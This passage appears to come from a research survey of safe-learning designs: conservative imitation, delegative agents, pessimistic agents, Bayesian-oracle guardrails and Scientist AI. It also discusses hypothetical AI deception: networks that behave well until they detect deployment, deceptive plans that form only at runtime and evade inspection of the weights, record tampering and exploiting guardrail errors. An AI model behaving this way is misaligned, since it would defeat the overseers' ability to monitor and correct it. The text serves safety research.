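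The method is ambitious because it is meant to handle beliefs and values together and doesn't limit the AI to plans that people can understand. It is also far from ready to build. Kosoy describes it as informal, and it specifies what the AI should aim for but not how to compute it. The agreement conjecture is unproven and isn't yet precisely stated, because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs and so doesn't always define a posterior.

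It is also unclear whether people are physicalist agents. If they aren't, the argument that the AI and its user will agree doesn't apply directly. Kosoy considers treating the user as Cartesian while the AI remains physicalist, but the AI might then ignore harms that the user cares about, because the theory can't give anything a negative value. She considers that restriction by far the framework's biggest problem and has since outlined a possible solution. Another option is an AI that treats the user's viewpoint as special instead of its own, but Kosoy has only sketched the mathematics.

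## Can a learner act safely when its prior may be wrong?

Designers who can't correct an AI's prior can still limit the harm a bad hypothesis can cause. For example, the AI can keep several hypotheses and ask a human, or refuse to act, when the hypotheses disagree about an action. Nearly all the guarantees for such designs require the true hypothesis to be in the AI's class, but the AI doesn't have to consider it the most likely.

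### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an AI that learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator and gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might choose. Earlier theory in this area assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a self-driving AI got a new car after every crash. This imitator has only one life, and in each round it does the following:

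1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. It finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to each action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and then updates on the choice.

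Suppose the AI manages someone's inbox and has three hypotheses about what its owner would do with a certain kind of message.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Reply | Leave it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 37% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 3% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Lowest | | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With $\alpha$ = 0.01, the AI keeps all three. It replies with probability 10%, leaves the message with probability 10%, never deletes it, and asks with probability 80%. If it asks and the owner replies to the message, the weights of A, B and C change to about 69.1%, 30.4% and 0.5%, which puts C below the cut-off. For the next such message, the AI uses only A and B, so it replies with probability 50%, leaves the message with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

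Even if C had 90% of the weight, the AI wouldn't delete the message as long as it kept A or B. More generally, while the AI keeps the true hypothesis, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. A malign hypothesis can then make the AI ask more questions, but can't make it do anything the demonstrator would never do.

### What the questions cost

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps this hypothesis forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. They also bound how often it asks:

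$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, questions become rarer over time, although they may never stop.

The designers have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$, so the bound grows roughly as $1/w^4$. Reducing the truth's prior weight by ten bits, a factor of $2^{10}$, added at most ten mistakes in the second section, but here it multiplies the bound by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. With two possible actions and $\alpha$ set to a hundredth of $w$, the bound is above $10^{43}$ if malign hypotheses leave the truth with a weight of $2^{-30}$.

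The bound can be extremely loose, however. In a toy example, the imitator chose the features of restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator. Of the about 12,300 recommendations it had to make, it asked for help with 487 on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If the prior was uniform, the theorem's bound for this case is about $10^{50}$.

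The hypotheses in this example made different predictions from the start, so each answer was informative. In such cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator act alone for an initial period, which would quickly raise the true hypothesis's weight. They add that this would help little if one rival first differed from the true hypothesis in the first round, another in the second, and so on. Malign hypotheses that predict correctly until an important decision would be even harder to remove, because they might not differ from the true hypothesis at all during the training period.

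Another of their theorems shows that events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator were always in charge remain unlikely under the imitator, provided that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator. For a sufficiently rare event, squaring its probability under the demonstrator lowers the bound by only about a factor of eight.

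All this fails if no hypothesis in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues accept that in many settings none will. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires estimating $w$, and they have no general method for doing that. Even a perfect imitator acts only as well as the person it imitates.

### Would it work for neural networks?

The imitator needs a list of weighted hypotheses, but SGD produces a single network. Hubinger and Kosoy debated whether the result could still apply to deep learning.

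Hubinger argued that developers will always prefer an efficient method like SGD to anything close to full Bayesian inference, however much computing power they have. If SGD finds roughly the most probable hypothesis, it doesn't supply the other hypotheses the imitator needs. Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference with some rich prior, and that training several networks from different random weights might produce several of the top hypotheses. Hubinger expected those networks to be very similar, and more so as networks get larger.

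The experiments in the seventh section give some support to each of them. D'Amour's 50 image classifiers differed noticeably on pixelated photographs, so comparing their answers could have revealed a problem. But a committee of CoinRun agents would mostly have agreed on running past the coin.

Kosoy also suggested training one network on a huge number of artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. The network would earn a reward for accurate predictions and nothing for asking the user. In Kosoy's rough version, it earns the reward only if its prediction doesn't overstate any outcome's probability by more than a small margin. Mistakes in artificial worlds do no damage, and the designers could count them. Hubinger objected that a high score in training doesn't guarantee that the network is pursuing the reward. The network has no equivalent of the imitator's safeguard, which is that the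 true hypothesis limits every action.

If a network fails at random, testing it in $n$ artificial worlds, each for as long as it will later be in use, can reduce the chance of failure to around $1/n$. Hubinger was more worried about a network that behaves well until it recognises that it is no longer in training. Kosoy answered that there would be nothing to recognise, because if the problem is realizable in Kosoy's sense, the real world is just another draw from the prior that generated the training worlds. Hubinger thought that any competitive AI would have enough information about the real world to tell the difference. Kosoy replied that this was an objection to realizability, which the original theorem also assumes, and not to deep learning. Hubinger agreed that, under this definition, the difficulty lay in realizability, but doubted that the assumption was of much practical use.

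They also disagreed about which networks a search would find. Kosoy argued that a malign network must encode which of its predictions are false, so a search powerful enough to find it could also find a network that uses the same information to abstain. Hubinger replied with the simplicity argument from the sixth section, that a local search would find a network with an arbitrary aim more easily than one with an aim we would be happy with.

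Kosoy seems right that deep learning isn't the only obstacle. But the defence depends on keeping real-world data out of training, and it is unclear whether a system trained that way could compete with today's models, which learn mostly from human text.

### Handing risky choices to an adviser

An AI that is meant to outperform its user can't just imitate the user. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent that pursues a reward in a world that may contain traps. The agent can hand any choice to an adviser. The adviser can be mediocre, as long as it never enters a trap and always has at least some small chance, $\varepsilon$, of taking the best long-term action.

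Each hypothesis describes both the world and the adviser's behaviour in it. The agent plans by Thompson sampling, like some of the game players in the third section, so it acts on one hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent lets the adviser choose instead. So if the true hypothesis hasn't been discarded, the agent acts alone only when the adviser might have taken the same action, which means the action doesn't lead to a trap.

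If the agent plans over about $H$ steps, its total regret grows roughly as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of choices it hands over grows roughly as $H^{1/4}$. When $H$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on those choices grows only tenfold, while the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth. No learner can achieve this without help in a world with traps, for the reasons given in the second section.

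However, the theorem covers only a finite list of $N$ hypotheses about worlds with finitely many states, and both bounds grow at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$. With a million hypotheses, that factor alone is a billion. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and if it discards the true one, the guarantee no longer holds. The assumption about the adviser may be the hardest to satisfy. In the fourth section's example, the user didn't know whether releasing the microbe was safe, and someone who doesn't know where the traps are can't be relied on to avoid them.

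### An agent that expects the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that, like an infra-Bayesian agent, judges each plan by its worst case, but takes that worst case over separate hypotheses about the world. The agent considers its most probable hypotheses, adding them until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward among them. It may let a human mentor choose instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it must do so if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

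The proof of its safety uses an idea much like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For any event that has never happened, such as the release of an engineered microbe, the agent's class includes a copy of the true world, except that in the copy the event leads to zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the copy and the true world make the same predictions, so the odds between them never change. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the copy among its hypotheses and won't itself cause the event. Unlike Leike and Hutter's agent, this one has a mentor who can cause the event, and if the reward continues afterward, the agent learns that the copy was wrong.

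The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world and $c$ is the weight of the copy relative to it. If both are 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999999. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, as long as a program could recognise it with limited computation.

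In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice as much reward, the agent comes to choose that one more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter do not bound how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks, and the agent is intractable except for very simple hypothesis classes. The agent is also as reluctant to cause a good event for the first time as a bad one. Once the mentor has taken a dangerous action without causing harm, the guarantee no longer covers that action.

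*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter target than usual for agents with a mentor. The agent's total regret over its life should approach zero as that life gets longer, so that it avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does. The usual target requires only that average regret per step shrink. If regret measures the added risk of catastrophe, an agent could meet the usual target while its total risk kept growing.

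### The most cautious plausible theory

A separate guardrail can also use worst-case reasoning to block another AI's dangerous actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. A majority could outvote that person, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, which can't be lower than the correct one.

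The guardrail selects plausible theories using the same rule and cut-off $\alpha$ as the imitator. It blocks an action if the chance of harm is above a threshold under any of these theories. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest estimate of the chance of harm among these theories is never below the true chance, regardless of how the data arise.

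This would have helped the AI in the fourth section, which gave the hypothesis that the microbe was unsafe a weight of 0.001%. With $\alpha$ set to one in a million, the guardrail would keep that hypothesis and block the release. Four successful laboratory trials, each giving one bit of evidence against the hypothesis, would push it below the cut-off. The user, who started at 1%, would then put the risk at about 0.06%, also low enough to justify a release. But until the trials were done, any other hypothesis with a millionth of the weight could also block the release.

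Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off with a simulated gambling machine that has ten levers. Each lever's average payout depends on a hidden code with 1,024 possible values, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages all the theories' estimates, and sometimes led to both more explosions and lower earnings. A 95% guarantee here would need $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks almost everything.

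The threshold also has to account for repeated actions, since a 10% risk of disaster per action becomes a 93% chance of at least one disaster over 25 actions.

One of their examples compares a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't show which is right. If $\alpha$ is low enough, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

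Overcaution may be the hardest problem, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A malign hypothesis could use such predictions to block every option except the one it favors. The true theory would still have to rate that option as safe, so the hypothesis would have less control than the simulators described in the fifth section. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the posterior, how to handle theories too large to write out in full, and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail.

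### Scientist AI

A guardrail needs something to estimate risks, and an AI with its own goals would be a bad choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops Scientist AI's central component, a predictor that estimates probabilities and is meant to have no goals.

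The design has two main safeguards. First, the training data separates facts from claims. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, and the predictor separately predicts whether the claim is true. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say, the distinction that worried Christiano in the sixth section. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and designers can't choose between versions based on how well things went after release.

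Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ describes predictors drawn at random, as they would be before training. It is the largest share of them that is dangerous at any one level of training loss. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

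Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, in the guardrail's estimates. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. This is a counting argument, like the ones about schemers in the sixth section, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It avoids the crudest mistake by comparing only predictors with similar loss. But people who think training may favour schemers believe that schemers are common among models with low loss, so they would dispute the value of $R$ before the theorem.

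The theorem also offers little protection against a bad prior, since it measures danger by the predictor's target, the Bayesian posterior. If that posterior favoured a malign hypothesis, a predictor that matched it perfectly could count as safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that the class contains a correct model of the world and that the prior is neutral, and they do not consider priors engineered to cause harm. Their example of a neutral prior favours short descriptions, but Christiano argued that this kind of prior could be malign without anyone intending it. Their hypotheses describe the world instead of one camera's pixels, which might remove part of the malign hypotheses' advantage, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

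The 2026 design also changes the guardrail, which now relies on the predictor's overall estimate, an approximate average over theories, instead of the most cautious plausible theory. It should therefore block fewer harmless actions, but it could now allow a harmful action if only a theory with little weight correctly predicts the harm. With this design, developers can't start from an existing language model and keep the guarantee. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

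### Can anyone see which hypothesis a network holds?

All these methods judge hypotheses by what they predict. Looking inside a network could in principle provide evidence that predictions don't. For example, if researchers could see whether a CoinRun agent was tracking the coin or the right-hand wall, they wouldn't have to move the coin to find out.

Understanding neural networks completely has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain all of a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

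Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

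*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with its size and training data unchanged.

If Cammarata is right, inspection will become much easier, but someone could understand most of a network's neurons and still not know which hypothesis it will act on. If an agent had one neuron that responds to coins and another that responds to walls, researchers would still need to know which one controls its movements when the two conflict. Hubinger raised the further possibility, in the exchange with Kosoy, that a network's weights might contain only a simple aim and a general procedure for finding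 and carrying out good strategies. A plan to deceive in service of that aim would form only while the network was running, so a search of the weights for such a plan would find nothing. A monitor that reads the network's activity as it runs has a better chance of catching the plan, if it can recognise it.
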